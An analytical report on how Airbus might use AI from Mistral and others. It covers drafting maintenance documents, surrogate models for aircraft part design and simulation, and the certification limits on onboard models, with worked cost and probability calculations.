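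*Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence* (Siebold, Loeve et al., 2026) reported in November that European defence ministries want to limit their dependence on American technology, and on Palantir in particular. Skywise is a civil platform, so this concern does not apply to it directly. But Airbus sells to the same ministries, and some of them may start to ask what software their suppliers use. If they object, Airbus would have to weigh that against the cost of moving about 50,000 users and many years of data connections.

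Google's position seems more secure for now, because Airbus said in June 2026 that it would keep using the company for everyday AI. Google also provides Airbus with more than office software. Google Cloud says that Airbus uses its computing services for OneAtlas, a satellite-image service to which Airbus began applying AI in 2016 to extract information for farmers, insurers and energy companies. Google Cloud also says that the error rate in detecting clouds fell from 11% to 3%. This is useful because software that monitors crops must distinguish clouds from the fields below. However, the figure comes from Google's own advertising, and it is little evidence of how well the software recognises anything else.

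In November 2026 Airbus and IBM's German subsidiary announced TerraShield, a joint project to develop AI for analysing satellite images, according to BFM Bourse's *Airbus et IBM s'associent pour développer une IA*. IBM's European research division had already worked with the European Space Agency to create TerraMind, a model that combines different types of data about the Earth and can help to spot methane leaks or changes in forests, as ESA (2025) reported. Despite the similar names, TerraShield may not use TerraMind.

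The IBM project is the best evidence that Airbus has not reserved its new AI work for Mistral, even in space, which the May agreement covers. Mistral is best known for language models, and Airbus may have judged that IBM knew more about satellite images. The choice also fits Airbus's policy of putting sovereignty first only for military work and critical intellectual property. If TerraShield has military customers, the choice of IBM will be harder to reconcile with that policy, because a German subsidiary still has an American owner.

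## Producing technical documents

Airbus plans to automate technical documents for commercial aircraft and helicopters. The task suits a language model well because the output is text and most of the facts in it already exist in engineering records. Errors are dangerous because people act on the text. A mechanic will probably use a wrong torque value, but would ask someone if an instruction were missing.

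### The documents and their rules

Factory workers follow production instructions, which set out the parts, tools and order of assembly. For certification, the manufacturer compiles calculations, test reports and safety analyses to show the aviation authority that the design meets each requirement. Airlines and helicopter operators receive maintenance manuals, parts catalogues, wiring diagrams and inspection schedules. Writers prepare all these documents from the same drawings, 3D models, bills of materials and test results.

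Aviation law regulates maintenance documents, which it calls instructions for continued airworthiness. The European code for large helicopters requires manuals to be practically arranged and in a language the aviation authority accepts. The American helicopter rule also requires troubleshooting information and the order and method of removing parts, with any necessary precautions. A manufacturer may refer to a supplier's manual, such as one for a pump, instead of repeating it, but guidance from EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, makes that manual part of the aircraft's own instructions. According to EASA's *Instructions for Continued Airworthiness (ICA)*, only the company that holds the aircraft's design approval can then change those instructions or recognise a new version of the supplier's manual.

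Manuals commonly follow a numbering system from the American airline industry, in which chapter 32, for example, covers landing gear and further digits identify the subsystem and unit. S1000D, an international specification for technical publications, replaces the book with a database. S-Series' *About S1000D* explains that writers store each procedure or description as a self-contained data module, and software assembles the manual from these modules. Each module also records its status and the aircraft it applies to. The specification grew out of a European effort in the 1980s to harmonise civil and military documents. Airbus sells both civil and military aircraft, including a jet from the 1980s, so its tools probably have to handle several generations of documents.

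The wording of these documents also follows rules. *Expert in the Loop* (Nieminen, 2025), a master's thesis written at the Swedish aircraft maker Saab, describes Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English for readers who are mostly not native speakers. A writer puts one instruction in each sentence and uses each word in one approved sense. "Check" is only a noun, so the writer tells a mechanic to "make sure" that a valve is closed. "Caution" marks a risk to equipment, while "warning" marks a risk to people.

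Suppose Airbus fits stronger mounting bolts to a helicopter's hydraulic pump and raises their tightening torque from 20 to 24 newton metres, starting with the 500th aircraft. The factory instruction, the parts catalogue and the installation procedure all have to change, but the manual must keep the old value for the first 499 aircraft. Under the UK CAA's *21.A.7 Instructions for continued airworthiness*, the British version of the European rule, the manufacturer must make such changes available to all known operators.

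Finding all the pages affected by a change can take longer than correcting them. *Reducing Technician Search Burden* (Ha, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which work on a single connector in the A320's anti-skid system required 62 sections of the maintenance manual and 11 other documents.

### From the design record to the approved page

Mensch and Faury gave only an outline of the process in *Airbus and Mistral AI*: the models draft from Airbus's data, people correct the drafts over several rounds, and experts validate the result. The companies haven't published the detailed steps, but for the pump a sensible system would work roughly like this:

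1. Airbus's digital staff connect the system to the design database, the parts lists and the published manuals, with the same access restrictions that apply to employees.
2. When engineers release the bolt change, search software collects the change notice, the new drawing, the parts-list entry and every published section that mentions the pump or its bolts. It filters them by revision and aircraft serial number as well as by subject.
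3. The language model receives this material with the current procedure and the writing rules, and drafts a new version in the required format.
4. Conventional software checks the draft's structure, vocabulary, part numbers, values and warnings.
5. A specialist compares the draft with the engineering records, corrects it and approves it. If the procedure is new, a mechanic tries it on an aircraft.
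6. The system stores the identifier and revision of the record behind each statement.

Much of the automatic checking needs no AI. An S1000D project can keep its own rules in a Business Rules Exchange module, a configuration file that, according to the publishing software vendor Adobe, spreads the permitted variations throughout a project. Software can reject a draft that breaks those rules. It can also check every number in the draft against the record it cites, which would expose an invented torque value. It would be less likely to detect a genuine value attached to the wrong bolt, so the specialist still has to understand the procedure.

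Recording the sources takes extra work at first but helps with every later change. If Airbus raises the torque again, the system can list the sentences that depend on the old record. The records also save time in review, because the specialist can open the right drawing directly.

### Retrieval, further training and where to begin

Airbus can either give a model the relevant records each time it writes (retrieval) or train it further on Airbus documents. Nieminen's thesis is the most relevant test of further training because it used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 for aircraft maintenance text. That model is small and several generations old.

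Nieminen assembled 917 examples to train and test the model. Of these, 804 paired maintenance engineers' text on removing and installing parts of the Gripen fighter with the version Saab's technical writers published. Three writers produced the other 113, which included summaries and explanations. Six writers then ranked outputs in 66 evaluations without knowing their source. They ranked the trained model's text first in 45% of evaluations, the text from Saab's experts in 38% and the original model's in 17%. These results don't mean that the model had overtaken the experts, because the published texts had lost their formatting and three of the six judges had helped create the training examples.

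The judges preferred the trained model to the other model in 13 of 18 evaluations that focused on Simplified Technical English, but in only 10 of 18 that focused on accuracy. Further training seems to have improved the model's style more than its accuracy, though the numbers are small. Training also fixes facts at a particular date, whereas a retrieval system can use a new torque value as soon as it is in the database.

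When a system uses retrieval, its search may miss the right page. Ha and colleagues tested this on the 961-page manual of the Cessna 172, a light aircraft, using 400 questions that a language model had written and specialists had reviewed. Their search software placed the correct page among its first five results 93% of the time, but put it first only 69% of the time. For questions about diagrams, those figures fell to 84% and 47%.

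Airbus should use retrieval, with exact filters for part and serial numbers, to supply the facts in its technical documents. *CAMB* (2025), a set of tests for civil aviation maintenance, reports that the search models it covers favour passages with a similar meaning but are less accurate at retrieving facts. The procedures for two versions of a pump may differ only in the torque, so a search by meaning could return the wrong one. Further training is worth adding if the drafts keep breaking the writing rules.

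Another choice is how much to let the model write. If it only revises an approved section, software can highlight the changed lines, and the reviewer can focus on those and their consequences. Having the model draft the full text could save more work on a new aircraft, but the reviewer then has to check every line. The writers Nieminen interviewed said that understanding the engineers' source text often took the most time, more than putting it into Simplified Technical English. A model that explains an obscure engineering note might therefore help them as much as one that drafts the page.

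Revisions to removal and installation procedures look like the best place to start, because they are repetitive and the reviewer can compare them with the old version. The airworthiness limitations section, which sets the mandatory limits on an aircraft's use, should come much later. For large aeroplanes, EASA requires this section to carry its own statement of approval, and the section includes the number of flights or flight hours for which the structural maintenance programme is valid.

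Certification documents are harder to judge. *Structured Document Generation for Industrial Equipment* (Lynch, Lorenzi and colleagues) describes an IBM application that drafts failure analyses, which list how equipment can fail and with what effects. Experts supervise each entry on screen. The same arrangement could help with an aircraft's safety analysis, but if the model overlooks a type of failure, there may be no existing record to reveal the omission.

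### How drafts go wrong

Wrong values and part numbers can enter when text is extracted from source documents, before the model writes anything. Jo (2025), in *A Compliance-Preserving Retrieval System for Aircraft MRO Task Search*, used an AI model to extract the text of 20 A320-family manuals from PDF files, with a character error rate of 1.14%. Readers can still understand a misspelt word, but a wrong digit in a part number can identify a different part. Checking the number against the parts list will catch the mistake unless the wrong number is also on the list. Taking such numbers directly from the database is safer.

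A single wrong word can be just as serious. One of Saab's writers found that a machine translation had rendered the Swedish for "defuelling" as "refuelling". Both are correct English words, so a vocabulary check might well have missed the error.

An outdated source is harder to detect, because the draft may reproduce it perfectly. Saab's engineers sometimes worked from older drawings, whose position numbers didn't match those in the published manual. For example, screw 5 in an engineer's text might be screw 6 in the manual. Comparing the draft with its source won't reveal the error. Detecting it requires software that also checks the drawing's revision, or someone who tries the procedure and finds that the number refers to a different screw.

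Missing warnings are probably the most dangerous failure, since nothing on the page looks wrong. When Ha and colleagues asked their system how to remove a radio antenna, the search returned five pages but not the one with the procedure. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, made up a procedure from a diagram on the next page. It left out the manual's first step, switching off the master switch, and put disconnecting the cable before removing the screws instead of after. Nieminen's trained model also dropped a safety step in one evaluation and a section on recommended torque values in another. Software can guard against this by listing the warnings in the source and rejecting any draft that omits one of them.

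Automatic quality scores are a poor substitute for such checks. Across 100 questions, Ha and colleagues measured an average similarity of 87% between the system's answers and the correct ones. That score depends on similar wording, so an answer that omits a safety step can still score well. Nieminen describes an earlier Saab project in which people read the text of the model that scored better on almost every measure and found that it frequently invented and repeated things.

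Reviewers are the last safeguard, but they can also miss errors. After many good drafts, they expect the next one to be good and start to skim. Approvals get faster and corrections rarer, which looks like progress until mechanics start reporting mistakes. Airbus could test reviewers by planting known errors in some drafts, counting how many they find, and removing any they miss before publication.

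### When drafting by machine stops saving time

The number of errors left in model-drafted documents depends on how many the reviewers catch. Suppose, for illustration, that a model drafts 1,000 sections and 2% of them contain an error. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors, two remain (1,000 × 0.02 × 0.10). If they catch only half, ten remain.

To compare the time, suppose that writing and checking a section by hand takes three hours and also leaves two errors per 1,000 sections. Correcting an error that a reviewer finds in a machine draft takes two hours. An error that reaches the published manual takes 300 hours to deal with, for instance because fifty operators each spend six hours on it.

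| How the 1,000 sections are produced | Errors left | Hours to write, review and correct | Hours lost to remaining errors | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, 3 hours each | 2 | 3,000 | 600 | 3,600 |
| Machine draft, 1-hour review, 90% caught | 2 | 1,036 | 600 | 1,636 |
| Machine draft, 30-minute review, 70% caught | 6 | 528 | 1,800 | 2,328 |
| Machine draft, 15-minute review, 50% caught | 10 | 270 | 3,000 | 3,270 |
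| Machine draft, 15-minute review, 40% caught | 12 | 266 | 3,600 | 3,866 |
| Machine draft, 3-hour review, 90% caught | 2 | 3,036 | 600 | 3,636 |

On these assumptions, the saving disappears if reviewers take almost three hours per section, which could happen if they have to look up every value themselves. It also disappears if they spend fifteen minutes per section and catch fewer than about 44% of the errors. Airbus might not notice the loss in the second case, because the operators bear most of the later cost and Airbus's own records would show 266 hours of work instead of 3,000.

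The model's error rate also matters. With a one-hour review that catches 90% of errors, machine drafting stops saving time when about 8% of drafts contain an error. The rate could plausibly be that high. The search software of Ha and colleagues missed the right page about 7% of the time even with five attempts, though not every miss would lead to an error, and a drafting system with exact part numbers should do better. This comparison also counts only hours, and a missing safety step could injure someone.

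### The time savings measured so far

Neither Airbus nor Mistral has published an error rate, a catch rate or a review time for this work. Research from elsewhere can't substitute for these figures, because most of it measures how quickly mechanics find an existing instruction. Nieminen tested drafting but measured the writers' preferences rather than the time they saved.

Jo ran the most realistic of these studies, with ten licensed technicians from a Korean airline. Each received the official titles of ten maintenance tasks, rephrased them in everyday language and searched for them in English and Korean. In 197 searches, the right task appeared among the first ten results 90.9% of the time, and a search took 18 seconds on average. The technicians estimated that a search with their usual methods took more than six minutes, and had taken about fifteen when they were juniors. The reported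 reduction in search time of at least 95% is therefore relative to their own estimates. The technicians also knew which task they were looking for, whereas a mechanic with an unexplained fault may not.

Commercial claims are larger but less well supported. The American company webAI says its system cut the time spent searching documents during one engine change from 16 hours to 20 minutes, according to Maintworld's *AI Cuts Aircraft Engine-Change Manual Searches From 16 Hours to 20 Minutes*. The company did not name the maintenance operation, and nobody has independently verified the result.

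Other researchers want the software to add information that the manual leaves out. Ha and Islam (2026), in *Beyond Maintenance Manual Multimodal RAG*, built a system that lists the tools for a task beside the procedure. Airbus's factory chatbot was meant to give similar information in answer to the torque-spanner question. Ha and Islam demonstrated their system on eight questions about one piston engine, which is enough to show that the idea works but too few to measure how often it fails.

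Jo's system is more restrictive. The language model only ranks task titles and never writes a procedure, because maintenance rules require technicians to read the certified manual itself, even if a rewritten version has the same meaning. That requirement makes it easier for Airbus to justify using a model to draft documents before they are approved than to justify a chatbot that rewrites the approved manual for an airline's mechanics. An expert can correct a draft before anyone uses it, but a mechanic who asks a chatbot for a torque value may be the only person who reads the answer.

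## Designing and simulating parts

Airbus also wants AI to speed up the design and simulation of parts, through what it called "aircraft part optimisation" and "ad-hoc support" for engineers (Airbus, 2026). Unlike a drafted maintenance instruction, a new part can't be checked against an existing engineering record, so an engineer has to calculate or measure how strong it is and how air flows around it.

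### Why design waits for simulation

An engineer who wants a lighter bracket for a wing starts by drawing a shape. Software divides it into a mesh of small elements, and the engineer specifies the material, the loads and the points where bolts hold the part. A program called a solver then calculates the stress in every element. If the stress beside one bolt hole is too high, the engineer thickens the metal there, makes a new mesh and runs the solver again. Airflow simulations follow the same cycle, except that the mesh fills the air around the object.

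Turbulent airflow takes especially large amounts of computing to simulate because the air swirls at every scale. A mesh fine enough to capture the smallest swirls would be far too large for industrial use, so engineers approximate them. *NeuralCFD* (Bleeker, Dorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to do this for cars. One calculates only the time-averaged flow, which takes less computing but can be inaccurate where air separates from the surface. A more accurate method calculates the larger swirls directly, at least away from the surface, and used 160 million cells per car in one public dataset.

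Each result takes a long time, and according to Mistral, the cost of computers, software licences and specialists also limits how many designs a team can try, so engineers often compare a handful when they would like to compare thousands. An AI agent that writes code gets its test results in 5 to 10 minutes, as Mensch said in *Airbus and Mistral AI*, but one that proposes a wing shape has to wait longer for the solver. A better language model would therefore do little for aircraft design by itself, because it would produce ideas faster than anyone could test them.

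### From old simulations to a shortlist

Physics AI is Mistral's answer to the wait. A project would typically go through five steps:

1. Engineers collect past simulations of similar parts, or run new ones that cover the range of shapes and conditions they want to explore.
2. They train a surrogate model on most of these. Software gives the model a shape, compares its predicted stresses or pressures with the solver's, and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.
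3. They test the model on the simulations they kept back.
4. A search program generates thousands of new shapes. The surrogate predicts the result for each one, and the program ranks the shapes that stay within the limits.
5. Engineers run the full solver on the best few. If it disagrees with the surrogate, they add the new results to the training data and search again.

A language model could direct the last two steps. Mensch plans for physics models to supply the numbers while language models imitate engineers' reasoning, and Mistral says it is enabling its agents to use existing engineering tools. An engineer might ask for a bracket that is 10% lighter, carries the same load and leaves room for a spanner. The language model would turn this request into limits for the search, run the surrogate, read the results, adjust the search and send the best shapes to the solver. In October 2026 Mistral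 announced work with the chipmaker NVIDIA on such a closed loop, using Mistral Large 4.

The language model can introduce an error into the list of limits. If it leaves out the space needed for a spanner, the search may return a bracket that is otherwise excellent but impossible to fit. The engineer should therefore take a few minutes to read the list before the search begins, since catching an omission then could save weeks.

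An illustrative calculation of the solver time this could save assumes that each solver run takes six hours, a new surrogate needs 500 training runs, and engineers confirm 20 of 10,000 candidate shapes with the solver.

| Approach | Training runs | Confirmation runs | Solver hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve all 10,000 shapes | 0 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| Train a new surrogate | 500 | 20 | 3,120 |
| Train it, find it unreliable, and repeat with 500 more runs | 1,000 | 40 | 6,240 |
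| Reuse suitable simulations from an archive | 0 | 20 | 120 |

The surrogate's own computing time hardly matters. At 0.6 seconds per shape, 10,000 predictions take 1 hour and 40 minutes.

But the first row overstates the surrogate's advantage, because no team would solve all 10,000 shapes. With the same 3,120 hours, engineers could solve 520 shapes directly, using earlier results to choose each new one. Established methods can also calculate, from one airflow solution, how to change a shape to reduce drag. A new surrogate is therefore worth building mainly when the range of shapes is wide or several projects can share it. The last row shows why old simulations are valuable, provided Airbus still has the geometry and settings used to run them.

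### Emmi's methods and their accuracy

Mistral got most of its published physics AI by buying Emmi. Emmi AI (2026) announced the sale on 19 May. Emmi had grown out of Johannes Kepler University Linz and the Austrian company NXAI in December 2024, according to The Next Web, and raised €15 million in 2025. The companies did not disclose the sale price, but unnamed sources put it close to €300 million in cash and shares, according to French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Buys Vienna's Emmi AI In +€300M Bid*. Emmi had already published the code for several of its methods, so Mistral was probably paying mainly for the people who know how to apply them.

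Mistral's *Physics AI research that's shaping the industry* (2026) lists Emmi's main publications, including a dataset of about 30,000 simulated airflows around wings near the speed of sound. The most relevant method for Airbus is AB-UPT (Anchored-Branched Universal Physics Transformer). A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, normally compares every piece of its input with every other piece. Doubling the number of pieces quadruples the number of comparisons, which becomes unmanageable with millions of mesh points. AB-UPT makes the full comparison only among several thousand "anchor" points. It then calculates the value at any other point by comparing that point with the anchors.

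In *AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (2025), Emmi's researchers Alkin, Kurle and colleagues tested the method on 1,698 simulations of variants of NASA's Common Research Model, a generic airliner design that researchers share. The simulations differed in features such as wing sweep and twist, fuselage width and the angle at which the aircraft met the air. The team trained one model for Mach 0.5 (half the speed of sound) and another for Mach 0.85, a typical cruising speed for a large airliner, because a combined model was no better.

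On simulations held out of training, the predicted lift and drag were always within 2% of the solver's values. Training took about 25 hours on one NVIDIA H100 processor. The model needed 0.6 seconds to predict the forces on a new shape, and about 25 seconds to predict the full flow on the surface and in the surrounding air. When the team cut the training set for Mach 0.85 from 448 simulations to 56, the errors in lift grew, but the predictions remained accurate.

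These are very good results for an easy version of Airbus's problem. The simulated aircraft had no engines or tail and was always in its cruise configuration, without extended flaps. All the variants also came from one basic design. The solver used the less computationally demanding, time-averaged method, so a surrogate that matches it perfectly will also reproduce its errors.

Outsiders from BMW, RWTH Aachen University and NVIDIA have tested AB-UPT too. *Ground-Wing* (Cenzato, Karch and colleagues, 2026) compared six surrogates on a racing car's front wing close to the ground. AB-UPT came first, with average errors of 0.85% in lift and 0.89% in drag. BMW is a Mistral customer, but bias towards Emmi is unlikely because three of the five models that AB-UPT beat were NVIDIA's.

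Most of Emmi's listed work concerns fluids, particles and plasma. Airbus's phrase "aircraft part optimisation" could equally refer to a bracket or a rib, for which engineers need to know the stress in solid material. AB-UPT's accuracy on wings is weak evidence of how well it would predict that stress.

### What can go wrong, and how to notice

A surrogate is least reliable on designs unlike those in its training data, which are often the ones engineers most want to explore. Cenzato and colleagues tested the models on wings with unusually high or low drag, and on wings with cross-sections that did not appear in training. The table gives the average errors of AB-UPT and of NVIDIA's GeoTransolver, which came second.

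| Test wings | AB-UPT, lift | AB-UPT, drag | GeoTransolver, lift | GeoTransolver, drag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training wings | 0.85% | 0.89% | 2.33% | 3.15% |
| Many with extreme drag | 2.82% | 1.92% | 7.89% | 6.44% |
| New cross-sections | 1.56% | 4.51% | 4.70% | 18.98% |

AB-UPT's drag error was five times as large on the new cross-sections, even though most of those were averages of two existing ones. The error would probably be larger still for a radically different wing. More varied training data can help. In *SuperWing*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained models on 28,856 simulations of 4,239 wings that did not all derive from one design. The models made good predictions for two well-known research aircraft, including NASA's, without further training.

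Some surrogates indicate when their predictions may be unreliable. *ShapeBench* (2026) describes NeuralFoil, a surrogate for wing cross-sections that rates how trustworthy each prediction is. Airbus could send every low-rated design to the solver. It would first have to test the surrogate on unfamiliar shapes to check that the ratings fall when the errors rise.

A small average error can also hide a large local one. A surrogate might predict the stress at a million points on a panel and be right everywhere except at 100 points around a bolt hole, where its values are 40% too low. The average error is then only 0.004%, yet a crack could start at that hole. Besides checking the average error, engineers should compare the surrogate's highest stress and its location with the solver's.

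Alkin and colleagues give an average error in surface pressure of only 0.079% at Mach 0.85, or 17.7 pascals. Those two numbers imply that they divided by about 22,400 pascals, roughly the pressure of the still air at cruising altitude. The wing's lift comes from much smaller differences in pressure, so the error is a larger percentage of those. The average error was 13.3% for the friction of air along the surface, which has no such large background value. The total forces were still accurate, so the model would be useful for comparing drag but less so for studying the flow at one spot.

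A surrogate's results can also break conservation laws, because it learns from examples instead of solving the equations. If a bracket carries 10 kilonewtons and the predicted forces at its bolts add up to 9.4, the prediction is wrong, and ordinary software can reject it. For airflow, the software can check that as much air leaves a region as enters it. Developers can also build some laws into the model. *CarBench* (2025) describes a constraint in AB-UPT that prevents certain predicted quantities, such as the swirl of the air, from having sources or sinks. But a prediction that satisfies every conservation law can still put the highest stress in the wrong place.

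The search makes errors worse because it favours shapes that the surrogate overrates. If 10,000 shapes were equally good and the surrogate's errors were random, with a standard deviation of 1%, the top-ranked shape would look almost 4% better than it was. The final solver runs are therefore essential even when the surrogate has done well in tests, and they will probably show that the top-ranked shape's advantage is smaller than the surrogate predicted.

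A model can also fail because of the mesh it is given. Alkin and colleagues first trained their model on meshes that the solver had refined around shock waves, and its accuracy fell sharply when they gave it a plain mesh of the same wing. An engineer with a new design has only the plain mesh, because the solver must run to produce the refined one. The researchers fixed the problem by training with plain meshes as input, but they would have missed it if they had tested only on the solver's meshes.

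### Help with testing and certification

Airbus has not described the support it wants for test and certification engineers. The term "ad-hoc" suggests an assistant that answers questions as they come up rather than a new step in the formal process. Much of its work would be searching for records and drafting documents, but physics models could help with the tests themselves.

In a strength test, technicians might glue 200 strain gauges to a wing panel and load it in stages. During the test, a surrogate model could predict each gauge's reading at the actual load. If gauge 57 reads 30% below its prediction, a language model could find its installation record and any earlier tests with a similar deviation. The glue might be bad, or the panel might be carrying the load differently than the designers expected. The engineer has to decide which, and may need to stop the test. An assistant that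 offers a plausible harmless explanation could lead the engineer to continue a test that should be stopped, so the automatic limits for stopping should stay in conventional software.

A surrogate could also help engineers choose where to put the gauges or which flight conditions to test first. A poor prediction would then waste some effort, but the measurements would still be valid.

The authority's main concern is whether the finished part meets the rules, however the engineer found its shape. If Airbus uses a surrogate only to choose a bracket, it can support its application with the same solver calculations and physical tests as before. European rules for large aeroplanes let a manufacturer rely on structural analysis where experience has shown the method to be reliable for that kind of structure, and require tests otherwise.

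Using the surrogate's predictions as evidence would be much harder. Airbus would have to show how they compare with physical tests, which shapes, materials and loads they are valid for, and how large the worst errors are. It would also have to keep the exact version of the model and its training data, since retraining could change the predictions. For a single bracket, this work would probably cost more than the solver runs the surrogate replaced.

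Fabrice Valentin, Airbus's head of AI strategy, described a similar division of labour in *Fabrice Valentin (Airbus)* (2026), an interview with the French business news site JDN. He said that AI can generate things that are then validated by deterministic tests, which always give the same result for the same input. He also said that certification authorities demand complete transparency about algorithms. He was speaking mainly about software on board aircraft, but the approach suits design even better, because engineers have time to run the solver before anyone flies. The interview's headline described physics AI with Mistral as future work, a field that Airbus "will explore".

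### What BMW and ASML have measured

BMW's project with Mistral is more specific than anything Airbus has announced. BMW Group (2026) says it runs thousands of virtual crash tests a week. It wants a model trained on its archive of more than a petabyte to identify where a car's structure absorbs energy, how materials behave under stress and which anomalies engineers should examine. BMW calls the AI a copilot and says it will not replace engineers. BMW has not published figures for accuracy or time saved.

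Mistral published some crash results of its own on 3 December 2026, when it released an early preview of Mistral Crash Dynamics, or Crashtral. Mistral describes it as its first physics foundation model, one trained broadly enough for customers to adapt it to their own products. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and predicts how a vehicle deforms in a frontal impact. Mistral trained it on 40,000 simulations of eight types of vehicle. *Mistral brings transformer scaling to crash physics* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that, with the same computing budget, it did better than eight models that each specialised in one vehicle.

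The most useful result for Airbus is that Crashtral needed fewer simulations to adapt to a new design. A Chinese commentator, 洗车日 (2026), reported in *Mistral跨界做物理基础模型，是要主攻工业AI赛道了吗？* that it reached the target accuracy on an unfamiliar truck with 44 simulations, while a specialist model needed 108. If the same ratio held for the 500 training runs in the illustrative calculation, about 204 would be enough, cutting the total from 3,120 solver hours to 1,344. *Mistral 发布其首个物理基础模型 Crashtral* (杨, 2026) reports that customers can also adapt the model on their own computers, since one NVIDIA H200 processor is enough for a mesh of 30 million points.

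Mistral measured all of this itself, and it measured the "millimeter-scale accuracy" against simulations, not crashed vehicles. The carmaker Stellantis is testing the model on its own data, and Mistral plans to release the weights in January 2027, which will let others check the claims. O'Shei doubts whether the predictions will stay accurate for unusual crumple zones and new arrangements of composite layers. Composites matter more to Airbus, which uses them in large parts of its newer aircraft. They can fail when their layers separate, whereas the steel in a car mostly bends and folds.

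Besides parts and surrogate models, ASML's project covers the control loops that keep its machines precise. Mistral said in May that ASML had started the work "with the intent to demonstrate" that such AI can create value, so there were no results to measure yet. In June, Mensch said that Mistral's models could improve the uptime of ASML's machines by reading their logs, but he gave no figure. That maintenance gain supports his view that operational work brings benefits first, but it is not evidence that physics AI has improved a part.

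## Putting models on board aircraft and spacecraft

In its May announcement, Airbus was most cautious about onboard models, writing only that the partners were "exploring" uses such as object recognition. The evidence for help with control tower communication is weaker, since it comes from the moderator's list at the Paris Air Forum. The evidence for in-flight pilot assistance is a little stronger, because Narayan mentioned it herself to Dubois.

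In *Airbus and Mistral AI*, Mensch also mentioned better safety on the ground and help with flight controls. Faury declined to give details, saying that Airbus preferred to keep its product ideas to itself but that Mistral had already made strong progress on some of them. Outsiders therefore can't tell which ideas have a team and a budget.

The control tower idea has the clearest history. Optimate, a research project that Airbus began in 2023, includes a virtual assistant meant to interpret controllers' instructions. Interpreting these instructions also suits Mistral better than object recognition, which a small image network can do and which Airbus has worked on for years without Mistral. Airbus's definition of AI on board covers both uses, since it includes recognition, reasoning by agents and generative AI.

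### What an aircraft's computers allow

Engineers need a guaranteed maximum response time for a vision model on an aircraft, because a good average can hide occasional long delays. A landing airliner travels about 70 metres a second. If a vision model usually processes a camera image within 50 milliseconds, the aircraft moves no more than 3.5 metres before the result is ready, but if the model occasionally takes a full second, that result is 70 metres out of date. Airbus calls its aim "time-deterministic" computer vision.

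An image network can usually meet such a time limit because it does the same number of calculations on every picture. A language model takes more time to produce a longer answer, so engineers can cap the answer's length or use the model only where a delay of a few seconds does no harm.

Limited memory and power further restrict which models can run on board. Mistral Large 4 is far too big, but Mistral also makes models with as few as three billion parameters. If engineers compress each parameter to half a byte, a model that size takes up 1.5 gigabytes, which a compact computer can hold. Small models generally store less knowledge and make more errors, though, and compression can add more errors.

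The aircraft also can't count on a connection. A helicopter in a mountain valley may lose its radio link when the pilot needs help, so the charts and manuals the model uses have to be on board too. Airbus wants its landing system to work where satellite navigation is unavailable. Updates are also slower, because mechanics have to install each approved version on every aircraft, whereas Mistral's engineers can change a model in a data centre overnight.

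### One failure in a billion flight hours

Valentin told JDN that Airbus traditionally works to a requirement of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, which he described as the search for absolute certainty. The requirement is extremely strict but still allows a small risk. Under the European rules for large aeroplanes, a catastrophic failure, one that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", which EASA's guidance interprets as an average probability of about one in a billion per flight hour or less. No single failure may have such an effect, however unlikely it is.

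Regulators derived the number from accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused about a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the permitted risk equally among them.

Testing alone can't prove that a system meets this requirement. If it fails at an average rate of *r* per hour, the probability of flying *T* hours without a failure is e^(−*rT*). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one failure per billion hours, Airbus would have to fly without a failure for so long that a system with exactly that rate would have only a 5% chance of doing the same. That requires *rT* to be about 3, so *T* is about three billion hours. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each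 flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 100 years to fly that many hours.

One failure during that flying would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours, or 158 years. Retraining the model would also make much of the earlier flying irrelevant, since the new version might fail in different situations. Simulators can produce hours far more quickly, but they only test the model in conditions their programmers thought to include.

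The burden is much lighter for failures with milder effects.

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest probability per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for 10,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major: much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | About 4 days |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 year |
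| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 100 years |

For aircraft hardware, engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of individual parts and add backups until the risk is low enough. Ordinary flight software doesn't wear out, so manufacturers prove it through a strict development process rather than by flying it for a century. They trace every line of code to a requirement and test it.

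A neural network doesn't fit this process. An inspector can read every line of the code that multiplies its parameters and still not know whether it will mistake a straight road for a runway, because its behaviour depends on millions of numbers that training software set. Valentin contrasted AI, which he called probabilistic, with the determinism that certification authorities expect. That is slightly misleading for an image network, because one with fixed parameters can give the same answer to the same picture every time. The uncertainty is about how it will respond to pictures that nobody has tested.

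### Giving the model a smaller job

Airbus can reduce the evidence it needs by giving the model less responsibility. If a wrong answer can cause a major failure at worst, the permitted probability of that failure is 10,000 times higher than for a catastrophic one.

The simplest way to put a model on board is to have it only give advice. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports on an example that EASA showed at its AI conference in Cologne in September 2026. The Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial has built a cockpit system that organises information for the crew, compares their options and points out what is uncertain. The company says "the pilot remains the decision-maker". Bad advice can still be dangerous, for example if the system recommends diverting to an airport whose runway is closed and the crew discovers this with little fuel left.

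Conventional software can also check the model's output before anything acts on it. Valentin made this point when he said AI agents can rely on deterministic tools. Suppose a vision model gives a badly wrong runway position on one landing in 10,000, and software that compares every position with the aircraft's other navigation sensors misses one bad position in 1,000. If the two errors are unrelated, a bad position gets through on one landing in 10 million.

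But the model's errors and the check's errors may be related. If 1% of the model's mistakes have a cause that also makes the check fail, such as a wrong runway coordinate in a database that both use, a bad position gets through about once in 900,000 landings, eleven times as often as if the errors were unrelated. A second vision model trained on the same pictures would be an especially poor check, because the same patch of fog could cause both to make an error. If every undetected error caused a crash, even one in 10 million landings would be about 33 times the permitted rate on three-hour flights.

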